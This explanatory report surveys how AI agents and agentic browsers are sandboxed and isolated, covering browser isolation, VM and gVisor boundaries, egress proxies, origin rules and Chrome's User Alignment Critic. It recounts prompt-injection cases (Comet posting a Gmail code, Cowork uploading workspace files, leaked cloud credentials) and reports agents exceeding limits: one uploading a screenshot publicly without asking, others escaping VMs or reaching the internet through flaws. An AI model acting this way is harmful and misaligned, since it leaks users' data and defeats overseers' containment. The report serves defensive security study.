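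The programme sends the department's web browsing to the cloud, except for sites ending in .mil and .gov (Murray, 2021, *Access to YouTube and social media coming to the Coast Guard*). Those official sites stay in the user's ordinary browser, while all others open in a browser on another machine. This is a coarse version of site isolation, with only two groups of sites. It protects official logins from a hostile page that takes over the remote browser, but it does less for a personal email account, which the user opens in the same remote browser as other outside sites.

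Isolation also let the department relax other restrictions. The Coast Guard had blocked YouTube, Facebook and commercial email on its unclassified network, and planned to unblock them for the first 24,000 users it moved to the service.

Reports on speed are mixed. DeHaan (2021), in *New IT initiative promises safer, faster web browsing experience for DoD employees*, quotes a specialist at Fort Knox who said load times fell by up to 50%. The specialist attributed this largely to moving security checks from the Defense Department's congested internet gateways to the cloud, so an organisation without such congestion shouldn't expect the same gain. Fifteen crew members tested the service at sea on the cutter *Legare*. Early reports were mostly positive, but at least one user complained that it slowed searches for spare parts. CISA says remote isolation does not harm the browsing experience, which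 is hard to reconcile with that complaint. The 2018 Defense Department guidance was more cautious and listed cost, limited capacity and a single point of failure as drawbacks.

The programme's security benefit is harder to measure. *Updates in Cyber Tools*, a DISA briefing (Lashley, 2022), reports 47.9 million "threats mitigated" in March 2022. Most were not known attacks. The total includes 9.7 million events for websites that the service had not categorised and 8.8 million for parked domains, which are registered addresses with no real website. Malware and phishing together made up less than 0.5%. The count also can't show how many events would have caused damage in an ordinary browser. The specialist at Fort Knox forecast that the programme would save the department about $130 million in incident costs through the 2024 fiscal year.

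### What remote isolation does not stop

Remote isolation does not stop a user from typing a password into a fake login page. The service accurately displays the page and relays the keystrokes, so the attacker receives the password. Malkhi and Reiter explicitly excluded this problem, protecting only data that users do not themselves give to a hostile applet. The Defense Department's service recorded 177,820 phishing events in March 2022, which it could do only because it also tries to identify bad sites. CISA lists a reduced need for security training as a benefit of isolation, but phishing is a good reason to keep the training.

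Files are another gap. A user can read a document in the remote browser but must download it to edit it in a program on the laptop. CISA recommends adding a file-transfer tool for this. The Defense Department's service scans files for viruses, compares them with known files and opens suspicious ones in a test environment to see what they do. These checks have to recognise a threat, so they lose the main advantage of isolation. If encryption forces the service to skip the virus scan, it can only mark the file as risky.

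The rendering is also a channel between the two machines, and it can carry data that neither the user nor the organisation meant to exchange.

### Where an agent's browser runs

An agent can use a browser on the provider's machines, a separate browser profile on the user's computer, or the browser where the user is already logged in. A separate profile has its own cookies, history and settings, and contains none of the user's logins.

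Cloudflare's products show how similar the first arrangement is to remote isolation for people. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare Browser Isolation (BISO)*, the company's Browser Run service used the same underlying system as its isolation product until May 2026. Cloudflare then moved Browser Run to containers, a common kind of sandbox, because the two services had different needs. *Kitesurf* describes a Cloudflare browser engine built for agents, whose sessions may last only a few seconds. The engine divides its work among several components, only one of which can access the network. All except the component that coordinates the session are disposable. Cost was one motive for the design, because a full copy of Chromium uses a lot of memory before the agent does anything useful.

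OpenAI has offered all three arrangements. Its ChatGPT agent, launched in July 2025, worked in a browser on OpenAI's machines, and users could take control to log in to a website. ChatGPT Atlas, released that October, put an agent in the user's own browser but also let users run it logged out.

*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) compares Atlas with six other products. Live Science's *AI web browsers 'aren't ready for the public,' scientists warn* lists the others as Claude for Chrome, Brave Leo, Chrome with Gemini, Microsoft Edge with Copilot, Firefox AI Mode and Perplexity Comet. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found wide differences in how the built-in agents could interact with web pages, and suggested that a lack of common standards may be the reason. A user who knows only that a product is an agentic browser therefore knows little about what its agent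 can reach.

Running the browser on the provider's machines protects the user's computer. This is useful because, as Trail of Bits notes, many agentic browsers run on versions of Chromium that are weeks or months behind on security updates. An attacker could use prompt injection to send such a browser to a page that exploits a known bug and takes over the browser. If the browser is in the cloud, the attacker gets control of a temporary machine instead of the user's laptop.

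The agent itself gains much less from remote isolation. The technique protects people by removing a page's code and leaving the words and pictures, which can't harm a laptop. But a prompt injection is made of words, so it can reach the agent's context from a cloud browser as easily as from a local one.

Running the browser on another machine also doesn't protect accounts whose credentials the user hands over. The hijacked agent in OpenAI's demonstration could have sent the resignation letter from a browser in a distant data centre if the user had logged in to the mailbox there. The emails were on a mail server, which accepts a valid login from either machine.

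### Separate browsing contexts

Trail of Bits recommends separating the agent's browsing from the user's accounts, wherever the browser runs. In January 2026 it advised makers of agentic browsers to run the agent's web tools in a separate browser or a minimal sandboxed engine. The tools then could not use or set the user's cookies, read or change the browsing history, or access data that websites have stored in the user's browser.

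This prevents two kinds of harm. The agent can't fetch private data from websites where the user is logged in, and a hostile page can't use the agent to change the user's own browser. In one of the firm's tests, a page got an agent to log the user in to an account the attacker controlled, where the user might then have entered private information. With a separate browser, the login would have affected only the agent's session.

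A hostile page can still hijack the agent, and the agent can send out any information it already has. If the user has pasted a medical letter into the conversation, a hijacked agent can leak it even if it has no logins.

Trail of Bits acknowledges that its advice removes much of the convenience that makes agentic browsers attractive. A logged-out agent can compare public prices or summarise news, but it can't answer the user's email or reorder last month's groceries. As a partial remedy, the firm suggests asking users to log in again inside the agent's browser when a task requires it. The extra logins are inconvenient, but they limit the damage to the accounts the user has chosen, so an agent logged in only to a grocery shop can't reach the user's bank account.

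The benefit lasts only if logins don't accumulate. If the agent's browser keeps every login, after a few months of tasks it will be logged in to many of the same accounts as the user's own browser. Discarding the session after each task prevents this, but then the user has to log in again every time.

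## Sandboxes, virtual machines and network limits for agents

A separate browser limits what an agent can reach through web pages, but many agents also run programs. A coding agent installs software, runs tests and edits files, using commands that the model writes as it goes. Without a sandbox, each command has all the permissions of the user who started the agent. Developers therefore put a boundary between those commands and the rest of the computer, called the host.

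*A field guide to sandboxes for AI* distinguishes a sandbox's boundary from its policy. The boundary keeps the agent's code away from the host, while the policy lists the files, network addresses and devices the code may still use. Even a strong boundary does little good if the policy lets the agent read every file and connect to any address.

### Four kinds of boundary

To open a file or send data, a program must make a request, called a system call, to the operating system's kernel. The main kinds of boundary differ in which kernel handles those requests.

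An operating-system sandbox is the weakest of these options. The agent's commands run as ordinary programs on the host and share its kernel, its installed software and usually most of its files, but the kernel blocks some of their requests. By default, commands in OpenAI's Codex can read almost any file, but they can write only in the workspace (the folder where the user started the agent) and have no network access. The same restrictions apply to every program that a command starts, as Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*.

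MacOS and Linux have suitable tools for sandboxing a coding agent, but Wiesen found none in Windows. Microsoft's AppContainer suits an app whose developer knows in advance what it will need, whereas a coding agent may run any tool on the computer. Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, would have cut the agent off from the user's project and tools, and Windows Home doesn't include it. Wiesen's first prototype blocked the network by changing settings that common programs check before they connect, so any program that ignored the settings could still connect. The current version runs commands under a separate Windows account and has the firewall block that account, which takes an administrator's permission to set up. OpenAI tells Codex users that they are relying on enforced limits and not just on the agent's intentions, which is true of network access on Windows only with the current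 version.

A container gives the agent's code its own view of files, processes and network connections, so the code normally can't see the host's. But the host's kernel still handles its system calls, and a flaw in the kernel or the container software can expose the host. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, cites a flaw in runc, a program that many agent sandboxes use to start containers. Before the developers patched it, a specially made container could reach the host's files.

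gVisor, a Google project, adds a layer between the container and the host. It is an ordinary program that does the work of a kernel, and it handles the container's system calls before anything reaches the real one. Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, ran several agents this way, one of them as root, the account with full control of a Linux system. They note that root inside gVisor has no such power over the host.

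A virtual machine, or guest, has its own complete kernel. A program called a hypervisor simulates its hardware, and the host's kernel interacts with the hypervisor rather than with the agent's code. A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine that starts quickly. Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026) describes a product that gives each agent its own microVM, with root access inside it. The agent can install anything, and the user can delete the whole machine afterwards.

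| Boundary | What handles the code's system calls | What the code shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | The host's kernel, which refuses some of them | Kernel, installed software and most files, often read-only |
| Container | The host's kernel | Kernel, and any folders the user connects |
| Container with gVisor | gVisor first | Kernel, but only through gVisor, and any connected folders |
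| Virtual machine | The guest's own kernel | Hardware, through the hypervisor, and any connected folders |

In all four, an agent can affect the host through connected folders. If the agent edits a project file inside Docker's microVM, the file on the host changes too. Some project files start programs automatically during a developer's normal work, so a harmful change made inside the sandbox can later run outside it with the user's permissions. Codex reduces this risk by making a few sensitive folders read-only, even inside the workspace. Docker advises users to review the agent's changes as they would a stranger's.

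### Anthropic's three arrangements

Anthropic uses three of these boundaries in its products, and chose among them according to where the agent runs and who uses it. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with a new file system for each session. None of the code runs on the user's computer, so the main concern is protecting Anthropic's systems, and protecting its customers from one another. Claude can do little damage there, but it also can't work on files on the user's computer or keep a workspace between sessions.

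Claude Code runs on the developer's own machine. At first it could read files freely but had to ask before writing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic thought this would work because developers can usually tell what a command will do. Within weeks, users were paying less attention to the requests, so the company added an operating-system sandbox. Inside the sandbox, Claude can read files, write in the workspace and run commands without asking, but it has no network access by default. Permission requests fell by 84%. A more privileged process outside the sandbox still decides whether to apply the restrictions to each command, so a tired user or a persuasive prompt injection can cause a command to run unrestricted.

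Claude Cowork's users are office workers, who often can't judge a shell command. Anthropic decided that these users needed a boundary that didn't depend on their approval, so it put the agent in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The virtual machine can access only the folder the user selects and a settings folder. The user's credentials stay in the host computer's keychain, the operating system's protected store for passwords. A shared folder can be read-only, fully writable, or writable without permission to delete.

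### Moving the agent loop

In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, including the harness that runs the agent loop. Claude worked as an ordinary Linux user, and no program outside the virtual machine had the authority to grant exceptions to its restrictions. A prompt injection that persuaded Claude to ask for an exception could not have obtained one.

The drawback was that Cowork became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, and Claude couldn't help the user find out why. Anthropic therefore moved the loop onto the host and left code execution in the virtual machine. The virtual machine still limits file and network access for any program Claude writes or runs.

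Anthropic says the move had minimal impact on security. That is plausible for harmful commands, which still run in the guest. But the harness now runs on the host and handles output from the guest, so a bug in the harness could do more damage than before. Chrome's browser process is in a similar position, so its developers kept complicated parsing out of it.

Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine and onto the host. These are programs that give an agent extra tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Inside the virtual machine, they were hard to audit, tended to break when it was updated, and couldn't work with host programs such as databases. Now that they run on the host, the virtual machine doesn't restrict them. Docker has the same arrangement and tells users to treat local MCP servers as trusted. An agent in a sound virtual machine can therefore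 still affect the host through a tool that runs there, so containing the agent also depends on which tools it is given.

### Limiting where data can go

Perot and Chen's demonstration shows why a boundary around the code isn't enough. They asked an agent in a gVisor sandbox for a screenshot of gVisor's public website, but the chat window couldn't display it. Without asking, the agent uploaded the screenshot to a public image-hosting service and replied with the link. This did no harm because the website was already public, but the agent could have sent a private document the same way, even with gVisor working correctly.

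Egress control limits outgoing traffic, and its strictest form is no network access at all. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a setup phase in the cloud version of Codex that can use the network to install software, after which the agent works offline by default. On a user's own computer, Codex also has no network access by default, and its search tool returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of opening live pages.

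Many tasks need a network connection. The usual compromise is to route all outgoing traffic through a proxy that allows only listed domains. The proxy in Codex permits nothing until the user adds a domain, and it blocks addresses on the local network even when their names are on the list. But the proxy is a separate setting, and turning on network access without it gives the agent's commands unrestricted access. OpenAI also warns that an attacker who controls a domain's DNS records may get around the check, and recommends additional lower-level controls where that is a concern. For its own employees' use of Codex, OpenAI allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

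An allowlist controls where data goes but not what it contains. Docker gives the example of github.com, a site for hosting software projects that most coding agents need. Docker's proxy can't distinguish an agent reading documentation there from one publishing the user's private files.

### Keeping credentials outside

Limits on network traffic matter less if the sandbox contains nothing worth stealing. Codex's cloud version makes secrets available during setup and removes them before the agent starts. This works for passwords needed only to install software, but not for those the agent needs to log in to a service during its task.

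Docker keeps such credentials on the host. The agent sends a request without the key, and the proxy adds the key after the request leaves the virtual machine, so the agent never has a key to leak. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends the same method to developers who run agents on their own machines, and calls the outside component a credential broker. One key stays readable in OpenAI's arrangement, but it can only connect the sandbox to OpenAI.

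A broker stops an agent from giving a key away, but not from misusing it. If the key allows deleting a database, a hijacked agent can send a deletion request and the broker will authenticate it. The key therefore needs narrow permissions. For each session, Cowork's virtual machine gets a reduced-permission token that Anthropic can cancel without affecting the user's own login.

### Two leaks through permitted paths

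In two of the incidents that Anthropic says taught it the most, data leaked without a sandbox escape. In one, an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed a prompt to a colleague, and Claude Code sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs of that prompt. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files by default, so in practice only the network block could have stopped the leak. Even that might have failed if the program had requested permission to connect, because the user had already trusted the email and might have approved the request.

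After the exercise, employees shared the working prompt in Anthropic's Slack to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's internal agents read Slack. The company then added a marker to the discussion so that it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

Someone outside Anthropic reported the other leak, which affected Cowork. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers to function, so their address was on its allowlist. A malicious file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the workspace to that account. The proxy let the files through because their destination was on the allowlist.

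Anthropic now suggests treating each allowlist entry as a grant of capabilities, rather than treating the list as a filter on destinations as it had before, because an agent allowed to contact a domain can use every function the domain offers. Cowork needed access to Anthropic's servers to run the model, but the entry that allowed this also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account.

The fix was to check whose account a request uses as well as where it is going. A new proxy passes requests to Anthropic only if they carry that virtual machine's session token. Chrome similarly compares a renderer's request with the site Chrome has assigned to that renderer, regardless of what site the renderer reports. However, Chrome's check runs outside the renderer, while Anthropic's proxy runs inside the virtual machine with the agent's code. Anthropic put it there because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's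 requests from those of any other customer. Code that took full control of the guest might be able to interfere with the proxy. Anthropic says that of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms, only the two outside the guest's kernel would survive such a takeover.

### Which components failed

Anthropic concludes from these incidents that the standard components worked and its own failed. The hypervisors, gVisor and the Linux filter for system calls were dependable, but the allowlist proxy, which Anthropic had written itself, let the files out. Claude Code had a similar weakness. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that made Claude Code process a project's files before asking the user whether to trust the project. In the most direct case, a hostile project could run code on the user's computer before the user had agreed to anything. Anthropic now delays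 that processing until the user has agreed to trust the project.

Other companies' agents have had similar problems. Rashidi reports that contestants at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a hacking competition, demonstrated flaws in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The rules excluded attacks that only manipulated the model, so a successful entry had to cross a security boundary in the software around it.

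Most of the severe bugs that Chrome's developers assigned to the trusted browser process in 2008 came from passing unchecked values to the operating system. Cowork's proxy similarly approved a request that it should have refused, and the virtual machine's network connection carried it. In both cases the weak point was the program that decides what may cross the boundary. A product's maker can't easily replace that program with a standard one, because it needs rules specific to the product, such as which Anthropic account belongs to a Cowork user. Chrome's browser process has the advantage that attackers and researchers have been testing it since 2008.

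Events since May have weakened the other half of Anthropic's conclusion. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents reached the internet through flaws in an off-the-shelf package server, their only permitted way out. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Trail of Bits, which tested agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and found that an ordinary virtual machine can't contain an agent with strong hacking skills, because the machine has too many features to attack. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes* (2026) reports that Firecracker, a minimal virtual machine, gave some containment but still had vulnerabilities. So a component has to be small, up to date and well tested against the kind of attacker it will face, as well as standard.

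### Using the browser as the sandbox

The browser is one of the most heavily attacked sandboxes, and it is already on the user's computer. In January 2026 Paul Kinlan, a developer advocate at Google, tested whether a browser could contain an agent like Cowork. Willison recounts in *the browser is the sandbox* that Kinlan reasoned that for 30 years browsers have had to run hostile code as soon as someone opens a link.

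Kinlan's *Co-do* is a web page that lets a model work on files in a folder the user chooses, and the browser blocks access to every other folder. The page's content security policy, a standard browser feature, allows it to connect only to the company whose model the user has selected. Co-do has 41 tools for tasks such as searching text or converting video, all in WebAssembly, a format for running compiled programs in a browser. These tools have no network access, and by default each can use up to 32 MB of memory and run for up to 30 seconds. Destructive operations require the user's approval unless the user changes the setting.

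Co-do's network policy has the same kind of gap as Cowork's had, because the content security policy checks the destination but not the account. But Cowork's agent could write and run a program that contacted Anthropic's servers, whereas Co-do's tools only process files, so a hijacked model would have fewer ways to exploit the gap in Co-do.

Co-do's narrow set of tools is also its main limitation. It can run only programs that someone has adapted for the browser, so it can't run a developer's own compiler or test suite. It depends on a file-access feature that Safari only partly supports. The experiment shows that a browser can confine an agent that edits and converts files, which covers some of what people use Cowork for, but Co-do is a demonstration and can't replace a coding agent's sandbox.

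### What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft provide

By late 2026 OpenAI's arrangements were much like Anthropic's. Codex uses containers in the cloud and an operating-system sandbox on the user's computer. OpenAI recommends that developers who run agents on their own infrastructure use isolated machines, such as virtual machines, with separate machines for users who must not share data.

Google sells sandboxes to companies that run agents on its cloud. Its Agent Sandbox is based on gVisor and also supports Kata Containers, which run each container inside a virtual machine. A new sandbox typically starts in less than a second, according to Google Cloud's documentation. Royal and Hockin (2026) report that the number of sandboxes on the service grew more than sixteenfold in under five months. Anthony (2026) reports in *Agent sandboxing* that in November Google executives presented Agent Substrate,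 an open-source system that isolates agents and frees computing power while they are idle.

Cowork and Docker's sandboxes both use Microsoft's virtualisation software on Windows, though OpenAI had to build its own sandbox there from Windows accounts, file permissions and firewall rules. Rashidi lists a flaw in Microsoft's own coding tools, GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio, that let an attacker inject commands. Microsoft has since patched it.

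### Access policy or stronger walls

Some engineers think the focus on containers and virtual machines is misplaced. In *Why your microVM sandbox solves a particular problem very well*, the developer decodebytes argues that a virtual machine addresses only the risk of code breaking out. An agent usually doesn't need to break out, because the user has already given it the project, the logins and a network connection. The developer therefore considers it more important to have a detailed policy specifying which folders the agent can read and which addresses it can contact. The developer promotes a sandbox called nono that enforces such policies, but recommends using a virtual machine as well.

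Both of Anthropic's leaks support the argument. In the February exercise, a virtual machine would not have prevented the leak if it had contained the credentials and had an open network connection. A much weaker operating-system sandbox would have been enough if it had hidden the credentials or blocked the traffic. Cowork already had a virtual machine, and the files leaked through an address that its network policy allowed. Anthropic fixed that leak by narrowing the policy, without changing the virtual machine.

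But in both cases the agent followed harmful instructions along a path that was already open. We can learn little from them about an agent that searches for a flaw in the containment itself, as GPT-5.6-Cyber did in the virtual machine tests. A policy also has to be enforced. OpenAI's first Windows prototype had the right policy, which was to block network access, but programs could ignore it. Rashidi describes a study of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands that developers had published on GitHub. Depending on the type of bypass, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were vulnerable. These lists are meant to cover every dangerous command, whereas a sandbox can deny access to a file no matter which command is used.

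Isolation and access control can also be combined, so the choice between them is less stark than decodebytes suggests. A hypervisor can't distinguish between files, but Cowork supplements its virtual machine with folder permissions and a check on each request to Anthropic. For most office work, where the agent has no reason to attack its own sandbox, narrowing those permissions will probably prevent more harm than a stronger hypervisor would. There is little data on how much each contributes, and Rashidi found that researchers almost never compare isolation and access control on the same benchmark.

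## Keeping websites and tools apart inside one agent

A sandbox or virtual machine puts one boundary around the whole agent, but everything the agent reads still goes into one context. Suppose a user has a bank's page and a recipe open in two tabs. Chrome keeps the two sites in separate processes, but when the user asks a built-in agent about both tabs, the browser gives the contents of both to the same model. Words on the recipe page can then affect what the model does with the bank's data, even though neither site has broken a rule.

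The agent may also have the user's logins, so the bank's page doesn't need to be open already. The agent can load and read it, which a script on the recipe site could never do. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, warns that a compromised agent with access to arbitrary sites effectively bypasses site isolation. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that in such a browser the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's defences against prompt injection.

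### Attacks on agentic browsers

In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib reported in *Agentic Browser Security* that Perplexity's browser Comet passed web pages to its model without separating them from the user's request. Both work for Brave, which was developing a competing agent. In their demonstration, a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit discussion in which an attacker had left a hidden comment. The agent followed the comment's instructions, took a one-time login code from the user's Gmail, and posted it on Reddit with the user's email address. The code and address let the attacker take over the user's Perplexity account.

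Perplexity released a fix two days after Brave reported the problem. Brave found the fix incomplete, but concluded in mid-August that the problem appeared to be solved. After publishing its findings, Brave discovered that Comet was still open to this kind of attack.

Trail of Bits sorts the failures it found in several unnamed products into four classes by where the data goes. In an "injection", outside text enters the agent's context. In "context in", private data from a website enters the context. In "reverse context in", something in the context changes the user's accounts or browser, as when a page got an agent to log the user in to an attacker's account. In "context out", information leaves the context in an outgoing request.

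The classes do more harm in combination. With an injection alone, the testers got an agent to say that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. By combining an injection with "context out", they extracted what the user had told the agent. When they added "context in", they also extracted data from other websites where the user was logged in. Blocking the agent from contacting arbitrary addresses would not have been enough to stop the leaks, because the testers also got data out through requests to sites the agent was allowed to contact.

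One of the firm's attacks needed only one website. The testers sent a direct message to a user's Instagram account, and when the user asked for a summary of the page or the latest message, the agent collected contact names or pieces of other messages for the attacker. The same-origin policy doesn't prevent this attack, because the hostile message and the private ones have the same origin.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven products in January and February 2026, using websites they had built. Four of them could read a frame from a different origin than the page around it: ChatGPT Atlas in its agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet. On Atlas, the researchers showed that the frame and the outer page could each steal data from the other. A malicious advertisement stealing from the page around it is the more realistic danger, because modern websites and browsers usually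 keep private content out of frames on other people's pages.

The other three products in that group could also read across origins and type into pages, so a successful injection could have done the same there. The researchers tried only simple injections on these three, and all of them failed. The results therefore show what an attacker would gain from a working injection, but not how hard it is to find one. An attacker would gain the most from Claude for Chrome, because it is a browser extension that can run its own scripts in any page.

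Firefox and Edge were much more restrictive. Firefox's AI Mode received the text of a page only when the user pressed a button, and it could not act on the page. Copilot in Edge could read several tabs at once but not the frames inside them, and it could not type or click. Those agents are safer largely because they do less. In their paper, Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommended that people avoid agentic browsers for now, though in a later FAQ they advise caution instead.

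Wang and colleagues measured how often data crosses between sites. In their benchmark, an agent first handles private information on one page, such as an airline booking, and then visits a page from another origin that contains an injection. A run counts as a leak only if the exact information ends up on the second page. Atlas, running GPT-5.5, leaked in 99 of 150 runs, and Comet, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, leaked in 92 of 150. The researchers had to operate these two products by hand, so they did only three runs for each pairing of page types. Nearly all the pages were imitations of real websites.

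The leak rate depended heavily on how much of the second page the attacker controlled. BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, leaked in 3–42% of runs with GPT-5.4 when the second page imitated Reddit, where an attacker can only post. It leaked in 81–100% of runs when the page imitated a Google form, which an attacker can write entirely. Letting another model refine the injected text raised the Reddit figures to 31–73%. No leaks were seen when the agent visited the same pages one after the other without the injections.

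### How often prompt injection succeeds

Anthropic cites much lower rates for its own models, such as 0.1% for a single attempt on Opus 4.7. VentureBeat and The Decoder have reported newer figures from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes with its models.

| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Browser extension, adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment | 1.4% with improved safeguards | Anthropic |
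| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Graphical interface | 17.8% on one attempt without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Browser agent | 31.5% per attempt without safeguards, 0.5% with them | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 2.0% for Opus 5 | The Decoder |
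| Opus 5, July 2026 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |

The rows come from different tests and don't form a single trend, but they show how much a rate depends on the setting. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but failed often when it worked through a graphical interface. For Opus 4.8 in the browser, most of the protection came from the safeguards around the model. A company that uses the same model in its own browser without those safeguards shouldn't expect a rate of 0.5%.

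An attack that works on 0.5% of attempts will still hijack about five agents if it reaches a thousand. Opus 5's result of no successful attacks in 129 scenarios is a clear improvement, and Anthropic counts resistance to prompt injection among the model's largest safety gains. But even if those scenarios were a random sample of attacks, a true success rate of around 2% could still have produced that result. Real attackers would also look for cases outside the sample.

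Callahan, writing for Forkast, reports that in August 2026 the firm Zenity Labs hijacked agents in Claude in Chrome, Gemini, Comet, Atlas and Copilot in Edge. The user only had to visit a compromised page, and some vendors declined to patch the problem. The report gives no success rates, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures, but it suggests that skilled attackers could still succeed.

OpenAI's figures are harder to compare. According to VentureBeat, the GPT-5.5 system card reports tests of only known attacks against connectors, which link the model to other services.

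### The extended same-origin rule

Suppose a user asks an agent to read a recipe on one website and put the ingredients in a cart at an online grocer. The user's webmail is open in another tab, and a stranger has hidden a prompt injection in a comment under the recipe. If nothing keeps the sites apart, the agent can fill the cart, but if the comment hijacks the agent, it can also read the user's mail and send it anywhere.

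Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to the agent's context. Every page or attachment that a tool loads adds its origin to a list for that conversation, and each file counts as its own origin. While the list is empty, the agent may send requests anywhere. When the list has one origin, the agent may send requests only to that origin. When it has two or more, the agent may send none, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model's output.

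Under this rule the agent can read the recipe, but it can't then open the grocer's site or the webmail. The user could copy the ingredients into a new conversation, in which the agent loads only the grocer's pages. The user would then be copying by hand again, which the same-origin policy has always permitted. A strict version of the rule might still fail at the checkout, since many shops put their payment pages on a different origin.

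Web search has a similar problem because results contain text from many sources. Trail of Bits would therefore allow a search only while the list is empty, and would treat the results as coming from several origins. The agent could answer a question from the results, but if the proposal is read literally, it could not open any of them.

The rule is easy to enforce because the harness only has to keep a list and compare addresses, and no text on a page can change the outcome. It doesn't stop leaks within one origin, so the Instagram agent could still have sent what it found to the attacker in an Instagram message. Trail of Bits presents the rule as a long-term direction that needs more research.

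### Chrome's Origin Sets

Google designed Chrome's agent to work across several sites, so it needed a looser rule. Parker describes two sets of origins that Chrome keeps for each session. The agent may read pages from "read-only" origins, and it may also click and type on pages from "read-writable" origins. The browser doesn't send the model any content from other origins. If a page contains an ad in a frame from an unrelated origin, the user sees the ad but the model doesn't.

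The planning model, which reads the web pages, proposes origins to use. A separate gating function decides whether each one is relevant to the user's task. This function sees no web content, so a hostile page can't give it instructions directly. When the agent or a page starts a navigation to a new origin, a model checks that the origin is relevant before Chrome adds it. A web address can carry stolen data, so Chrome also uses a fixed check to limit the addresses the model generates to known public ones.

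For the recipe task, the gating function should give the agent read-only access to the recipe site and read-write access to the grocer's site. The task doesn't involve webmail, so the agent shouldn't get access to it, even though it is open and logged in. A hijacked agent could still misuse the grocer's site, for example by adding the wrong items or posting private information in a public product review.

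Chrome first shipped a simpler version that kept only the read-writable set, so the agent could type on any site it could read. The recipe site would have been in that set, and the origin check would not have stopped a hijacked agent from posting the user's delivery address in a comment there. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) states that Chrome limits the agent to origins strictly relevant to the task. That description fits either version because it doesn't mention separate permissions for reading and writing.

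| Action by the agent | No separation | Trail of Bits' rule | Origin Sets as designed | Chrome's first version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the recipe | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Then fill the cart at the grocer | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read the open webmail | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked if the gating function judges it irrelevant | Blocked if the gating function judges it irrelevant |
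| Post a comment on the recipe site | Allowed | Allowed while the recipe is the only page loaded | Blocked | Allowed |

The table covers only the origin rules. Chrome has other checks that might stop the comment.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that Google hasn't explained how Chrome decides which origins are relevant or how well that decision withstands malicious input. Keeping web content away from the gating function helps, but the function still judges proposals from a planner that has read the hostile page. If the page hijacks the planner, it could propose a site that sounds plausible for the task. The sets also don't limit what the agent does at an origin once that origin is in the writable set.

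### The User Alignment Critic

Chrome checks individual actions with a second Gemini model called the User Alignment Critic. After the planner chooses an action, the Critic compares it with the user's goal and approves or rejects it. The Critic receives a description of the action but none of the unfiltered page content. If it rejects the action, the planner gets feedback and tries again, and can hand control back to the user after repeated failures.

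The Critic should be able to recognise that reading email has nothing to do with filling a cart. An extra bottle of vanilla extract is harder to judge, because without the recipe the Critic can't check whether the dish needs any. The Critic can also be influenced indirectly, because the description it reads comes from a planner that may already be following someone else's instructions. The Critic is a model making a judgement, and Google treats it as one layer among several.

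Some of the other layers are fixed rules. Chrome asks the user before the agent visits any site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks and medical portals. It also asks before the agent signs in with a saved password, which the model never sees. For purchases, payments and messages, Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause", because a model has to recognise that the action is consequential. Another classifier scans each page for prompt injections. Google offers researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating serious breaches of these boundaries.

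### Separate apps and separate plans

Tools can interfere with one another just as websites can. Many agents like OpenClaw accept skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with programs, for doing a particular job. Pirch and colleagues report that marketplaces offer over a million skills, and that the security service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious ones in February 2026. A skill's instructions go into the same context as everything else, and the model decides at run time which tools to use, so a malicious weather-report skill may affect how the agent handles email.

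IsolateGPT, a research system, runs each app in its own environment, with its own model session and memory, much as Chrome gives each site its own process. A central component passes requests between apps through a defined interface. In the recipe task, the part that reads the recipe would never have the user's mail in its context. It would still have to send the ingredients to the shopping app, and that message could contain an injection. Isolation would limit the injection to what the shopping app can do.

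CaMeL, developed at Google DeepMind, separates planning from reading. A planning model sees the user's request but no untrusted data, and writes a short program. Here the program would fetch the recipe, extract the ingredients and add each one to the cart. A second model, which has no tools, reads the page and returns the ingredients. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. Before calling a tool, it checks the data's origins against a policy.

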